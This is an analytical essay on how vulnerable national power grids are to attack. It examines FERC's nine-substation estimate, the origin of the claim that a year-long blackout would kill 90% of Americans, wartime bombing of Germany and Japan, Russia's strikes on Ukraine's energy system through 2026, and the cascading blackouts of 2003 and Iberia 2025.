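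Wellinghoff had a better case for sharing the results with the owners of the substations, who can't fix a weakness they don't know about. Between June and October 2013, he and his staff briefed industry representatives, federal officials and congressional staff. FERC gave the inspectors 103 non-disclosure agreements signed by people from the industry. LaFleur herself told the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee that FERC had used its modelling to advise owners on improving their security. The inspectors agreed that sharing was important, but they pointed out that the government could do this without declaring the material unclassified, for example by helping people in the industry get security clearances.

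None of this required a newspaper article. FERC ordered work on a mandatory security standard, the largest change in policy, on 7 March 2014, five days before the Journal's article appeared. For that change at least, the timing gives little support to the possible defense that publicity forces companies to act when private briefings don't. Earlier coverage of Metcalf may have helped bring about the order, but it concerned an attack that had already happened and did not depend on an estimate of how few substations an attacker would need.

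In their letter to the Inspector General, Landrieu and Murkowski called the disclosure "highly irresponsible or worse", but admitted that they did not know whether the FERC documents were credible. That uncertainty weakened their criticism, because publishing a sound estimate might have encouraged an attacker, while a badly exaggerated one would mainly have misled the public, and the remedy for that was to release the assumptions.

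A list of substations would help an attacker more than the number nine or the assumptions behind it, and the public does not need the list. The number alone gives an attacker little practical help but can cause considerable alarm. The three general assumptions that the Energy Department later described do not identify any target, and people need them to judge whether the number means anything.

In 2014, the public learned the figure of nine substations but not most of the assumptions behind it. FERC told the Senate that the Journal's reporter had filed Freedom of Information Act requests in January and February, asking about the study's method as well as the locations. FERC refused to release the material. After the article appeared, it answered the senators' questions about method and software separately from its published answers. Readers could learn from press reports that the scenario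 involved a day of high demand, but the assumption that every safety system had failed became public in the inspectors' report of 30 January 2015, more than ten months after the figure.

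## The claim that a year without electricity would kill nine in ten Americans

The nine-substation estimate concerned how the power might go off. Another well-known estimate is that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year if it stayed off. The country had about 300 million people when this figure became known, so that would mean up to about 270 million deaths.

People who quote the figure usually credit the EMP Commission, a panel of scientists, engineers and former officials that Congress set up in 2001. It worked, with long breaks, until 2017. An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of electromagnetic energy that can damage electrical equipment over a wide area. A nuclear explosion at high altitude can cause one. The Commission thought the pulse itself was unlikely to hurt anyone except some people who depend on electronic medical devices. Nearly all the deaths would come from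 the loss of services, so much of the reasoning would apply to a year-long national blackout from any cause.

### A question about a novel

On 10 July 2008 the Commission's chairman, the physicist William Graham, testified at a hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2008). Roscoe Bartlett, a Maryland Republican who had pressed Congress for years to take EMP seriously, told Graham about an unpublished novel called *One Second After*, which follows a community in the hills of North Carolina for a year after an EMP attack. By the end of the year, 90% of Americans are dead and 25,000 people are alive in New York City. The hill communities lose 80% of their people. Bartlett asked Graham whether this was realistic.

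"We think that is in the correct range," Graham replied. He said that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure in a country of 300 million people, most of whom do not produce their own food as people once did. Ten percent of the population would be 30 million, which he said was probably about how many could survive in "a basically rural economy".

Graham seems to have taken the novel's survival rate, converted it into a number of people and judged that the number sounded right. That supports the figure much less than an independent estimate would.

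The figure is older than this exchange. Lowell Wood, another commissioner, had used it at a Senate hearing in March 2005, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security* (2005). He said the outcome could range from something like an ordinary large blackout, with essentially no deaths, to an attack that "might cause the deaths of 90 percent" of Americans. Later in the hearing he said that if the lights stayed off for more than a year, the Commission's estimate was "tens of millions" of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more", and then added that most Americans would die. Thirty million deaths, a tenth of the population, would fit the estimate he attributed to the Commission.

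Popular Mechanics, in a passage quoted by the conservative site NewsBusters, dismissed the 90% claim as taken directly from a science fiction novel. The novel is unlikely to be the only source, since Wood testified four years before it came out. The novelist may have got the number from people around the Commission.

### From testimony to "estimate"

Others soon described the figure as the Commission's own calculation. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, and Peter Vincent Pry, who had served on the Commission's staff, wrote that the Commission had "estimated" that up to 90% of the population could die within 12 months of a nationwide blackout, as quoted in Physics Today's *Could an electric armageddon bring civilization to a cold, dark halt?* Woolsey's written testimony to the Senate, *Heading Toward An EMP Catastrophe* (2015), presented the figure as a Commission warning. When a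 senator asked him about it at the hearing, he said that the Commission's 2008 report dealt with the matter briefly and that there were two estimates, two-thirds dead and 90% dead, according to Power Magazine's *Expert*. These estimates differ by about 70 million deaths.

The Task Force on National and Homeland Security, a private group, also attributed the figure to the Commission in a report quoted in Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2023). By March 2025 William Forstchen, the novel's author, was citing the Commission for the death toll in his own book, according to AllSides' *Author* (2025).

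The report Woolsey meant is the EMP Commission's *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008). Its preface says that after a long loss of power "many people may ultimately die". Its chapters on food, water and the effects on people, where a calculation would belong, contain no national death toll. The commission's *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017) says that an extended blackout could kill "a large fraction of the American people", and notes that fewer than 60 million people lived in the country in the 1800s. It does not calculate a percentage from that comparison.

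The best evidence about the figure's origin comes from the Commission's own leaders. *North Korea Nuclear EMP Attack*, a statement to Congress by Graham and Pry (2017), quotes an ally who used the 90% figure and adds a footnote to support it. The footnote cites no study. It quotes Graham's 2008 answer about the rural economy, but omits the opening sentence, in which he endorsed the novel's figure, and does not mention the novel. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, an article defending the Commission, also relies on the 2005 and 2008 hearings. The Commission's chairman endorsed the figure while testifying on the Commission's behalf, but the Commission is not known to have calculated it.

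### What the rural-economy argument implies

Graham assumes that the number of survivors would equal the number of people the land could feed without modern technology. On that assumption, if the land could feed 30 million people out of a population of 300 million, 90% would die.

The result depends entirely on K, and the Commission's own historical figures suggest a higher value. According to its 2008 report, 76 million people lived in the United States in 1900, about 30 million of them on farms. Those 30 million also fed the other 46 million. A K of 76 million gives a death toll of 75%, and a K of 60 million gives 80%. Woolsey's lower estimate of two-thirds would need a K of 100 million. Any of these death tolls would be among the worst disasters in history, but the 90% figure is right only if the country could support no more people than it did around 1860.

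K may be lower today than in 1900, because farmers then had horses, hand tools and the skills to use them. The commissioners noted that less than 2% of Americans now live on farms and that there is no large reserve of skilled farm workers for an emergency. They also wrote that the productivity of the American farmer had risen more than 50-fold since 1900. (Their population figures imply about 26-fold, from 2.5 people fed per farm resident to 67, though exports would raise this.) Most of that increase came from saving labour, and people with no other work could do some of that labour, though badly at first. Food production per acre matters more for survival, and by the same rough reckoning it rose a little under fourfold.

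K is also the population that the land could support indefinitely, whereas the claim is about deaths in the first year. A country that could grow food for only 80 million people would not lose everyone else within a year if it had enough stored food and could distribute it.

### Four conditions

A single attack could kill 270 million people in this way only if the damage covered nearly the whole country, nobody could restore a useful amount of power for a year, little help could arrive from outside, and people failed to find other ways to get food and water.

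Engineers disagree about how far the damage would extend. The most detailed public study is *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse and the Bulk Power System* (2019), by the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry. It concluded that an attack could black out a region of several states but would probably not bring down the whole national grid. It also expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, if utilities protected certain equipment beforehand. *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (OTH Journal, 2019) objected that the institute had assumed too mild an attack and left out data from Soviet tests that the Commission considered more realistic.

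Both sides have interests, since utilities might have to pay for protection and the Commission's members had spent years campaigning for it. The physical evidence is also inconclusive. Wood told the Senate that nobody had ever carried out a large-scale EMP attack, so the forecasts involved two large extrapolations, from nuclear tests in the early 1960s to laboratory experiments, and from damaged equipment in a laboratory to damage across a country. A forecast of deaths needs a third extrapolation, from damaged equipment to its effects on people, for which the Commission had much less evidence. At the same hearing, Peter Fonash, the official responsible for keeping the government's telecommunications working in emergencies, said that his agency's tests pointed to serious disruption of the telephone network followed by rapid restoration.

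The condition about repair is the least well supported. In 2008 the commissioners wrote that "significant parts" of the electrical system could be out of service for months to a year or more, mainly because some components come from abroad and take up to a year to arrive. By 2017 they thought that a nationwide blackout could plausibly last a year or longer. The one source they cited for this was *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack*, a study that, judging by its title, is mostly about satellites. As with the 18 months in the nine-substation story, the wait for a new transformer is not the same as the length of the blackout. The 90% claim requires the whole country to go without even a few hours of electricity a day for pumps, fuel depots and grain mills.

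The strongest argument for the claim concerns outside help. After a hurricane, crews and supplies come from undamaged places nearby, which Pry called the "edge effect". The EMP Commission argued that a national blackout would leave few undamaged places to send help, and that each region's repair crews would be busy at home. Pry had studied storms in a 2003 staff paper for the Commission, released in 2017 as *Life Without Electricity*. Hurricane Andrew affected only a small part of Florida in 1992, yet distant states sent equipment, and the country was short of transformers for a year.

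But outside help would disappear only if the blackout were national. In their 2017 statement, Graham and Pry cited an estimate, based on research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that an attack comparable to one Soviet test would leave about 40% of Americans without power for 4 to 10 years. The other 60% would still have electricity. Even if everyone without power died, which nobody has shown would happen, the toll would be less than half the novel's.

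The Commission reviewed eleven blackouts, natural disasters and terrorist attacks and found that most people had behaved well. It found no breakdown of order in Auckland, New Zealand, where a power failure in 1998 lasted more than five weeks. The Commission doubted that people would behave as well after an EMP attack, because in the cases it studied they knew that normal life would return. That doubt is reasonable but unproven, and a death toll of 90% assumes that people would find few effective ways to adapt.

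The Commission's figures on food are the biggest problem for its chairman's estimate. The three-day food supply that popular versions of the claim attribute to cities is at most what shops hold. The 2008 report put private grain stocks in the United States at more than 255 million tonnes. A kilogram of grain contains roughly 3,400 kilocalories and a person needs about 2,100 a day, so those stocks hold enough calories to feed 300 million people for more than three years. Stocks are far lower just before the harvest, and people would have to move and process the grain with little fuel or power. The commissioners recognised this and urged the government to plan for it. Still, the size of the stocks means that a famine in the first year would come mainly from a failure to deliver food that already existed.

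### Farming without industry

After the first year, survival would depend more on what farmers could grow. The best work on this comes from researchers linked to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to prevent famine after global catastrophes. One of their earlier papers, *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, observed that previous writers had simply assumed that mass starvation would follow, because modern farming depends on industry for fertiliser and much else.

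Moersdorf, Rivers, Denkenberger and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated the loss instead. They fitted a statistical model relating worldwide yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat to climate, soil and industrial inputs such as fertiliser, pesticides and machinery, then used it to simulate the loss of those inputs. In the first year, with farmers rationing their remaining stocks, the simulated yields fell by 15 to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, the loss was 35 to 48%. Losses were much worse in heavily industrial farming regions, including parts of North America, where they reached up to 75%.

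Even the highest of those losses would not directly determine how many people die, because the United States grows far more grain than its people eat. American farmers harvested nearly 380 million tonnes of maize in 2024, most of which went to animals, fuel and exports. If the harvest fell by 75% everywhere, which is worse than the model predicts, the remaining maize alone would still contain about a fifth more calories than 340 million people need in a year. A diet of maize would be poor, and the model covers only what grows in the field, not whether anyone can harvest, move or grind it. But the model does not support the idea that the land could feed only 30 million people.

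Countries that import food might be worse off. *Food Trade Disruption after Global Catastrophes* (Jehn and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, modelled the grain trade and found that most countries could lose between a quarter and a half of their imports after a worldwide loss of infrastructure. The United States is a large exporter, so this threatens Americans less than the people who buy from them.

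*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the opposite disaster, in which all American farming and foreign trade stop but infrastructure survives. In this scenario, large food reserves give the country time to scale up other ways of making food. The comparison suggests that much depends on transport and industry, because the same reserves would be much less useful if nobody could distribute them.

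### Deaths in Puerto Rico and Texas

No rich country has gone a year without electricity, but Puerto Rico came closer than most places. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of its grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months for power. The government at first counted 64 deaths, which was far too low because it left out most people who died later from causes such as interrupted medical care.

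*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households about deaths. It compared the death rate from the storm to the end of 2017 with the official rate for the same months of 2016, and estimated 4,645 additional deaths. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the sample contained few deaths. The households had gone without electricity for 84 days on average, and respondents attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted health care.

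Santos-Burgoa and colleagues (2018) used death records instead, in a study that the island's government commissioned. They modelled how many people would have died without the hurricane and compared this with the deaths recorded up to February 2018. They estimated 2,975 additional deaths, with a range of 2,658 to 3,290, after accounting for the roughly 8% of the population who left the island. When they assumed that nobody had left, the estimate fell to 1,191, because a larger population would have had more deaths even without the hurricane.

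The Texas outage of February 2021 was much shorter. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power during a severe cold spell, some for several days. The Texas Department of State Health Services reviewed death certificates and other records and attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most from the cold. BuzzFeed News compared total deaths that week with the number expected from earlier years and estimated about 700 additional deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. Both counts include people whom the cold would have killed even with the power on, just as the figures for Puerto Rico include deaths from wind and floods.

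The 2,975 deaths and the average of 84 days give Puerto Rico a rate of about 11 additional deaths per million person-days without power. If that rate held for a year across a country of 330 million, about 1.3 million people would die, or 0.4% of the population. The upper end of the survey's range would give 3.7 million, or 1.1%. These figures are very rough, and a national blackout would probably be deadlier than they imply, because Puerto Ricans had federal aid, imported food and fuel, and flights to the mainland.

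A year-long blackout would kill 90% of the population only if the average death rate were about 230 times Puerto Rico's, or 80 times the upper estimate for Puerto Rico. More interruptions to medical care could not raise the rate that much, because most people can survive a year without such care. Most of the dead would have to be people who were healthy when the power went off and then died of hunger, thirst, disease or violence.

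## The case that societies absorb damage and recover

Critics of the fragility argument accept that a few strikes can cause a large blackout, but they dispute what would happen over the next few months. For 90% of Americans to die, people would have to go a year without finding other ways to get food and water, and the critics think no bombed or blacked-out population has ever behaved like that.

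When a service fails, people repair and improvise, but they also start to need less of it. Factories close, and families heat a single room. Lower consumption makes stocks last longer while repairs restore output. Electricity is a harder case because a grid stores very little and use must match supply from moment to moment. Operators therefore have to ration from the first hour. They can cut off each district in turn, which gives everyone some power each day even when supply is only half of demand.

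An attacker has to keep up with repairs. If the attacker disables *a* facilities a week and each takes *r* weeks to repair, about *a* × *r* facilities will eventually be out of service at any time. With two-week repairs, keeping 50 facilities out of service for a year requires 25 successful strikes a week, or 1,300 in total. With year-long repairs, it requires only the first 50. These numbers are invented, but both sides could accept the formula. They disagree about *r*, and about how much it grows as crews tire and spare parts run out.

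### Germany and Japan under bombing

Experts have wrongly predicted social collapse before. In 1937 British planners expected sixty days of German bombing to kill 600,000 people. A year later a group of psychiatrists told the government to prepare for three to four million psychiatric casualties within six months, as Richard Titmuss recorded in his official history of wartime social policy. German attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, and the predicted mass breakdowns did not happen. But the planners had overestimated how heavily Germany would bomb as well as the psychological effect, so their mistake is weak evidence about how a society would withstand heavier bombing.

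Germany went through much heavier bombing. Allied aircraft dropped about 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) estimates that the bombing killed about 300,000 German civilians and made 7.5 million homeless. Yet the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942, before the Allies attacked the aircraft factories.

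The bombing of Germany's ball-bearing industry came closest to a test of the fragility argument. German war production depended on ball bearings, and about half the supply came from the area around a single town. After the first heavy raid, in August 1943, production there fell to 35% of its earlier level. The Americans lost so many bombers in a second raid that they did not return for four months. Meanwhile the Germans dispersed the industry, recovered machines, which had survived better than the buildings, redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing, and drew on their stocks. By the autumn of 1944 output had returned to its old level, and the investigators found no measurable effect on essential war production. In the MIT study of nuclear attacks, Sastry and colleagues assumed that undamaged equipment would stand idle for lack of one crucial product, but German engineers worked around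 the bearing shortage before their stocks ran out.

The Survey concluded that "no indispensable industry was permanently put out of commission by a single attack", and that the bombers had to keep going back. They attacked one large synthetic-fuel plant 22 times over a year. The plant kept restarting, but its output averaged only 9% of capacity. The synthetic-fuel plants' combined monthly production fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 between the spring and September of 1944. German railways loaded about 900,000 wagons a week in August 1944 and 214,000 by early March 1945.

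By then the economy was collapsing. The investigators called Allied air power decisive in western Europe, and defenders of bombing still quote that verdict, as in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Was Decisive* (2009). The attackers did eventually disable German society, but it took them years, thousands of aircraft and several invading armies.

The German case is also a less impressive example of resilience than the aircraft figures suggest. Germany entered the war with a lot of spare capacity, including factories that ran only one shift, and managers could draw on it as the bombing got worse. The Allies also never made electricity a main target, because they assumed that the German grid could replace power lost in one area with power from another. The Survey thought this assumption was wrong. So nobody knows how German industry would have coped with a long blackout.

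The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that Germans lost confidence in victory and in their leaders but "continued to work efficiently as long as the physical means of production remained". It attributed this partly to the police state, which left people little choice.

Allied aircraft dropped about 160,800 tons of bombs on Japan's home islands, roughly an eighth of the tonnage that fell on Germany. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* on the Pacific War estimates that air attacks, including the two atomic bombs, killed about 330,000 civilians. About 30% of the urban population lost their homes. By the summer of 1945 the average diet had fallen to about 1,680 calories a day. Of the people surveyed, 64% said that at some point before the surrender they had felt unable to go on with the war. But trains were running through Hiroshima 48 hours after the bomb,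 and the government kept enough control to order a surrender that its forces obeyed.

The Allied blockade was another reason the Japanese economy was failing. The Allies had sunk or disabled most of the merchant fleet, so many of the refineries they bombed had no oil and many of the steel mills lacked ore. The Survey described the economy as being "destroyed twice over". This supports the fragility side's point that an undamaged plant stops when its supplies do. But the blockade took more than three years, during which Japan lost nearly nine million tons of shipping, and Japan was an island economy that imported most of its oil and much of its ore.

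### Why governments and crowds seldom break

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape examined every strategic air campaign from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991 to find out when bombing makes a government give in. He later put the number of campaigns at 40 (*Hammer and Anvil*, 2022). He concluded that air power succeeds by defeating the enemy's military strategy, not by attacking its economy, people or leaders. Governments will accept a great deal of civilian suffering when they are fighting for something they value. Bombed civilians tend to direct their anger at the attacker, or are too busy coping to organise against their rulers.

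Pape studied surrender, which is different from disablement. A government could refuse every demand while its people starved, or give in while the shops were still full. His cases are therefore indirect evidence about whether societies keep working. They are still somewhat informative, because many of these governments went on directing a war under heavy attack, which they could hardly have done if they had stopped functioning.

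Forecasts of collapse also tend to assume that ordinary people will turn on one another. Disaster researchers distinguish panic from fear, which almost everyone feels in serious danger. Panic means fleeing wildly or losing control, with no thought for anyone else. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) summarises decades of fieldwork that found very little of it. People are more likely to look for their relatives, help whoever is nearby and leave in reasonable order.

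Witnesses may still call what they saw a panic. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) quotes a construction worker who described "mass panic" on the stairs of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. Yet nearly everyone below the floors the aircraft hit got out alive, which would have been difficult if people had been fighting each other on the way down.

Crime is less predictable. During the New York blackout of 1977, which lasted about a day, looting was widespread and police arrested more than 3,000 people. The much larger blackout of 2003 brought little disorder to the city, so the loss of power alone cannot explain the difference. Most of the disasters that sociologists have studied were also short, and the victims expected help. This research is good evidence against the idea that social order collapses in the first days, but we can't infer much from it about the third month of a blackout, when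 people may no longer expect help.

### Ukraine's energy system since October 2022

The best modern evidence about long disruption comes from Ukraine. Russia began large-scale missile and drone attacks on the country's energy system in October 2022 and was still carrying them out in November 2026. Cyberattacks have played a smaller part.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, has tracked how much electricity Ukraine could generate on demand. The figures below come from the IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025). The last is a forecast by Ukraine's energy ministry and covers all generation.

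| Time | Capacity available (gigawatts) | Share of pre-war capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 38 | 100% |
| After the first year of war | about 19 | 50% |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 | 32% |
| Before the winter of 2024/25 | about 15 | 39% |
| Before the winter of 2025/26 | 17.6 | 46% |

Ukraine kept a national grid despite losing two-thirds of its generating capacity. Some of the early loss came from Russia occupying power stations rather than bombing them.

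Part of the explanation is that Ukraine began with far more generating capacity than it needed, and a country with less to spare would have run short sooner. Demand peaked at 18 gigawatts in the winter of 2023/24, less than half of what the country could generate before the war. Demand had fallen since 2022, as Russia took territory, factories closed and millions of people left. Critics of the fragility argument expect demand to fall with supply, and it did, but much of the fall came from these losses rather than from adaptation.

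The IEA was too pessimistic about the following winter. It warned that demand might reach 18.5 gigawatts and exceed supply by as much as 6, but demand peaked at 16.5. Ukraine could generate about 15 gigawatts and import up to 2.1 more, so on paper it had slightly more than it needed, although damaged lines could still leave some places short. The outcome depended a good deal on luck, since the agency attributed the lower demand mainly to mild weather.

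Ukraine repeatedly restored its energy supplies, but the gains lasted only until the next attack. By the summer of 2025 it had repaired enough to export more electricity than it imported, and in September it exported 635 gigawatt-hours, the most in any month since the invasion. Attacks early in the year cut gas production by 40%, and crews restored it fully over the spring and summer. Then, in October, new attacks stopped almost 60% of it. Workers had only recently rebuilt a large power station destroyed in the spring of 2024 when Russia severely damaged it again in September 2025.

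The winter that followed was much worse. Russia made eight large-scale attacks on the energy system in October and November 2025, according to UN findings in Ukrinform's *Number of civilian casualties rises significantly over past six months* (2025), and operators restricted supply for up to 18 hours a day. Some regions also lost water and heating for several hours to several days. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) counted at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities between December and May, and at least 74 on the central heating systems that serve most urban households, according to Global Issues' *UN details humanitarian toll of strikes on Ukrainian power industry* (2026). It was the coldest winter since 2010, and hundreds of thousands of people lost their heating. Emergency power cuts often affected millions, according to OHCHR's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure* (2026).

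Eighteen hours without power in a day is a severe hardship, but people can use the other six to charge batteries, pump water and cook. The most extreme forecasts for the United States do not allow for this partial supply. Rationing power this way also means that someone is still running the grid and deciding who gets power next.

A managing director of the World Bank said in February 2026 that Ukraine's institutions continued to function and its communities continued to adapt (Bjerde 2026). She was launching a joint estimate of war damage and recovery costs, and a lender has reason to sound hopeful, but Ukraine was still governing itself after four years of war.

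Attacks increased again in the autumn. Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes on the sector between September and late November 2026, or about twelve a day, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). There were 128 in one week of November, and repair crews went back to work after each all-clear, according to Myrnyi's *Russia launches 128 attacks on Ukraine's energy grid in a single week* (2026). *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a few days later almost 700,000 families had no power and repairs around Kyiv were taking four days. At two or three people per family, that is 1.4 to 2.1 million people. Most of the rest of the country had power for scheduled parts of the day.

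Nine substations is a very small number compared with these. Russia has hit Ukraine's energy system thousands of times without keeping the whole country dark for even a week. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many of the strikes did little damage, hitting a distribution line is not the same as destroying a major substation, and Ukraine's air defences stopped many weapons. But real attackers face obstacles like these, and FERC's simulations began after its imaginary attackers had overcome them.

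It is uncertain whether Ukraine can keep this up. Oleksandr Danylyuk of RUSI, a British defence institute, told ABC News that the attacks were overwhelming the country's ability to repair the damage. The UN human rights office had already said in June that Ukraine could not fully restore its generating capacity before the next winter. Outsiders cannot easily check either judgement because Ukraine restricts data that might help Russia. *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine* (Carr, Meissner and Mikhnych, 2025) relied largely on news and social media and warned that the condition of the grid and its transformers was unclear.

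### The harm, and who paid for the recovery

A working state did not protect people from serious harm. The UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine drew on accounts from 255 people who lived through the winter of 2025/26, when temperatures fell to minus 21°C. *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026) describes a man in Kyiv who tried to stay awake at night because he feared freezing to death. Older people who could not risk using the lifts stayed in unheated flats during air raids, some without medicine or life-support devices. Schools closed for long periods. The Commission concluded that Russia had intended to deprive civilians of essential services and make them suffer, and that this was a crime against humanity.

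Nobody has a good figure for how many people the power cuts have killed. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) records 2,957 civilians killed and 17,218 injured between January and October 2026, 63% more casualties than in the same months of 2025. But that count covers casualties from all weapons, most of them unconnected with attacks on energy, and excludes pensioners who died of cold and patients whose treatment stopped when the power failed. Puerto Rico's first official count after Hurricane Maria missed most deaths of this kind, and they may be just as hard to identify in Ukraine.

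Displacement figures are also a poor measure of the energy campaign's effect. By 2025 UN agencies counted more than five million Ukrainian refugees abroad and more than three million people displaced inside the country, but most had fled the fighting or the occupation, many of them before the campaign began. Their departure reduced both electricity demand and the workforce. A society that loses a large part of its population is functioning in a reduced form, and someone who counted that as failure would find the Ukrainian evidence less encouraging.

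Other countries have paid for much of the recovery. According to Bjerde, the World Bank Group has mobilised over $88 billion for Ukraine since February 2022 and disbursed nearly $66 billion of it. Only part of that went to infrastructure. Ukraine relied on European loans of €500 million and €300 million and a Norwegian grant of €83 million to buy gas for the winter of 2025/26. Donors have also sent spare equipment.

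Imported electricity also helped Ukraine. Engineers connected its grid to the rest of Europe's in March 2022, within weeks of the invasion. In 2024 the country imported a record 4,436 gigawatt-hours. That is an average of only half a gigawatt, but at peak times imports could cover about an eighth of demand, which can save a grid from emergency cuts. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, said in the agency's *10 key energy actions that can help safeguard Ukraine's fragile energy security* that the system had survived its first two winters under attack through the "resilience, courage and ingenuity" of Ukrainians and the solidarity of their partners.

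Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) estimated in February that rebuilding and modernising the energy sector would cost $90.6 billion over ten years, 34% more than in the previous assessment. Some of the increase may reflect more ambitious plans rather than new damage, but Ukraine has clearly not been repairing its energy system as fast as Russia has been damaging it. It has relied on spare capacity, makeshift arrangements and foreign money, which it could not do indefinitely.

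### What the fragility side replies

People who believe societies are fragile can accept nearly all of this evidence and still object that Germany, Japan and Ukraine had time to learn. German managers dispersed their factories over months, and Ukrainian engineers had been under attack for years by the time of the worst winter. All three countries had governments that could ration supplies and send repair crews where they were needed. Ukraine also had help from rich neighbours with undamaged grids, which would largely disappear if the whole continent lost power at once. None of the three faced a sudden, unexpected loss of essential services everywhere.

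On 23 November 2022, six weeks into Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power grid, strikes left most of the country's consumers without electricity and cut all its nuclear power stations off from the grid. This is strong evidence that one day of attacks can black out most of a large country, as people who argue that societies are fragile have always maintained. But operators reconnected the nuclear stations within about two days, and although power cuts continued for months, the country did not remain blacked out.

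The Iberian blackout of 2025 was even more sudden and complete, but power returned overnight because almost nothing had broken. Ukraine's grid has suffered far more damage, but over four years, and most of it has worked on most days. The fragility argument requires a national blackout that also destroys so much essential equipment that operators can't even start to ration what is left. No modern country has experienced this. An attacker who struck only a handful of places could cause it only if the first failures wrecked equipment the attacker hadn't hit.

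## Whether one failure spreads to the rest

A handful of strikes could disable a country only if the failures spread far beyond the places hit. Power grids sometimes fail this way even without an attack. The two sides disagree about how far the failures would spread and how much equipment they would ruin.

### The blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in northern Ohio began to fail, partly because the local utility had not kept trees away from them. For about an hour, the power moved to other lines after each loss and the flows settled again. Then, just before 16:06, an overloaded line disconnected and the failures sped up. Seven minutes later, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

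The overloaded line had no short circuit. Grids use relays, devices that automatically disconnect a line when they detect the high current and low voltage of a short circuit. An overloaded line in a weakened grid can produce the same readings. Relays therefore disconnected sound lines, the power shifted to other lines, and more relays disconnected lines in turn. The investigators found that the relays had worked as designed.

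The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people (other accounts say 55 million). Parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling cuts for more than a week. Nobody could have stopped the cascade by hand once it had started, but the task force concluded that it had been preventable. Disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand in the area where it began, before the overloaded line failed, might have prevented it. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the whole affected area.

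This supports the fragility side's central claim. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must be able to withstand one loss. After several losses in one part of Ohio, one more failure blacked out much of the north-east.

But the cascade stopped, and most of the eastern grid kept its power. Swings in voltage and current weaken with distance, and areas with many high-voltage lines absorbed them better. The relays also cut the north-east off from the rest of the eastern grid, so the disturbance could not spread south or west.

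The isolated north-east then broke up into islands. An island keeps its power only if its generators match demand almost second by second. If demand is higher, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. Automatic equipment then disconnects some customers to restore the balance, which is called load shedding. North American rules called for enough of this equipment to shed at least 25 to 30% of demand.

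Power stayed on in most of New England and the Canadian Maritime provinces, and for about half of the demand in western New York. Most of the rest lost power. In New York, load shedding disconnected more than 10,000 megawatts of demand, but much of the state still blacked out. Generators made this worse, because about 84% of those that shut down did so after the islands had formed, when their power was needed most. Some disconnected as a protective measure when conditions did not justify it, and many had settings that did not fit with the load shedding.

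The surviving islands support the Energy Department's objection to FERC's nine-substation study, but most of the people in a collapsing region may live outside them, as they did in 2003. An island can also collapse as soon as it forms. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how one overloaded line disconnected, the area's two remaining connections followed, and the isolated area collapsed because it was too far out of balance for load shedding to save it.

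### A different kind of cascade

The Iberian blackout of April 2025 spread through high voltage, not overloaded lines. It was the first blackout of this kind in Europe, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

Generators disconnect to protect themselves if the grid's voltage rises too far. Many generators also help to hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the energy in an alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. When one of these generators disconnects, the voltage rises further, and more may disconnect.

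In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two episodes of oscillation. Operators damped them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. Spain had equipment that could lower it, but operators had to switch it on by hand, and only about 58% of its capacity was connected when the voltage began its final rise. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when they generated less. Some generators were set to disconnect at voltages they were supposed to withstand.

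More than 2.5 gigawatts of generation went offline in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Seconds later, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe's grid and their links to France disconnected. More than 50 million people lost power, some of them until early the next morning. The experts could not explain every step, including why about 200 megawatts of small wind and solar units cut their output or disconnected.

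Load shedding worked as designed here too, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. The problem in Spain was high voltage, and disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further because lines that carry less power tend to have a higher voltage. The experts' simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that heavier rotating machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the European grid.

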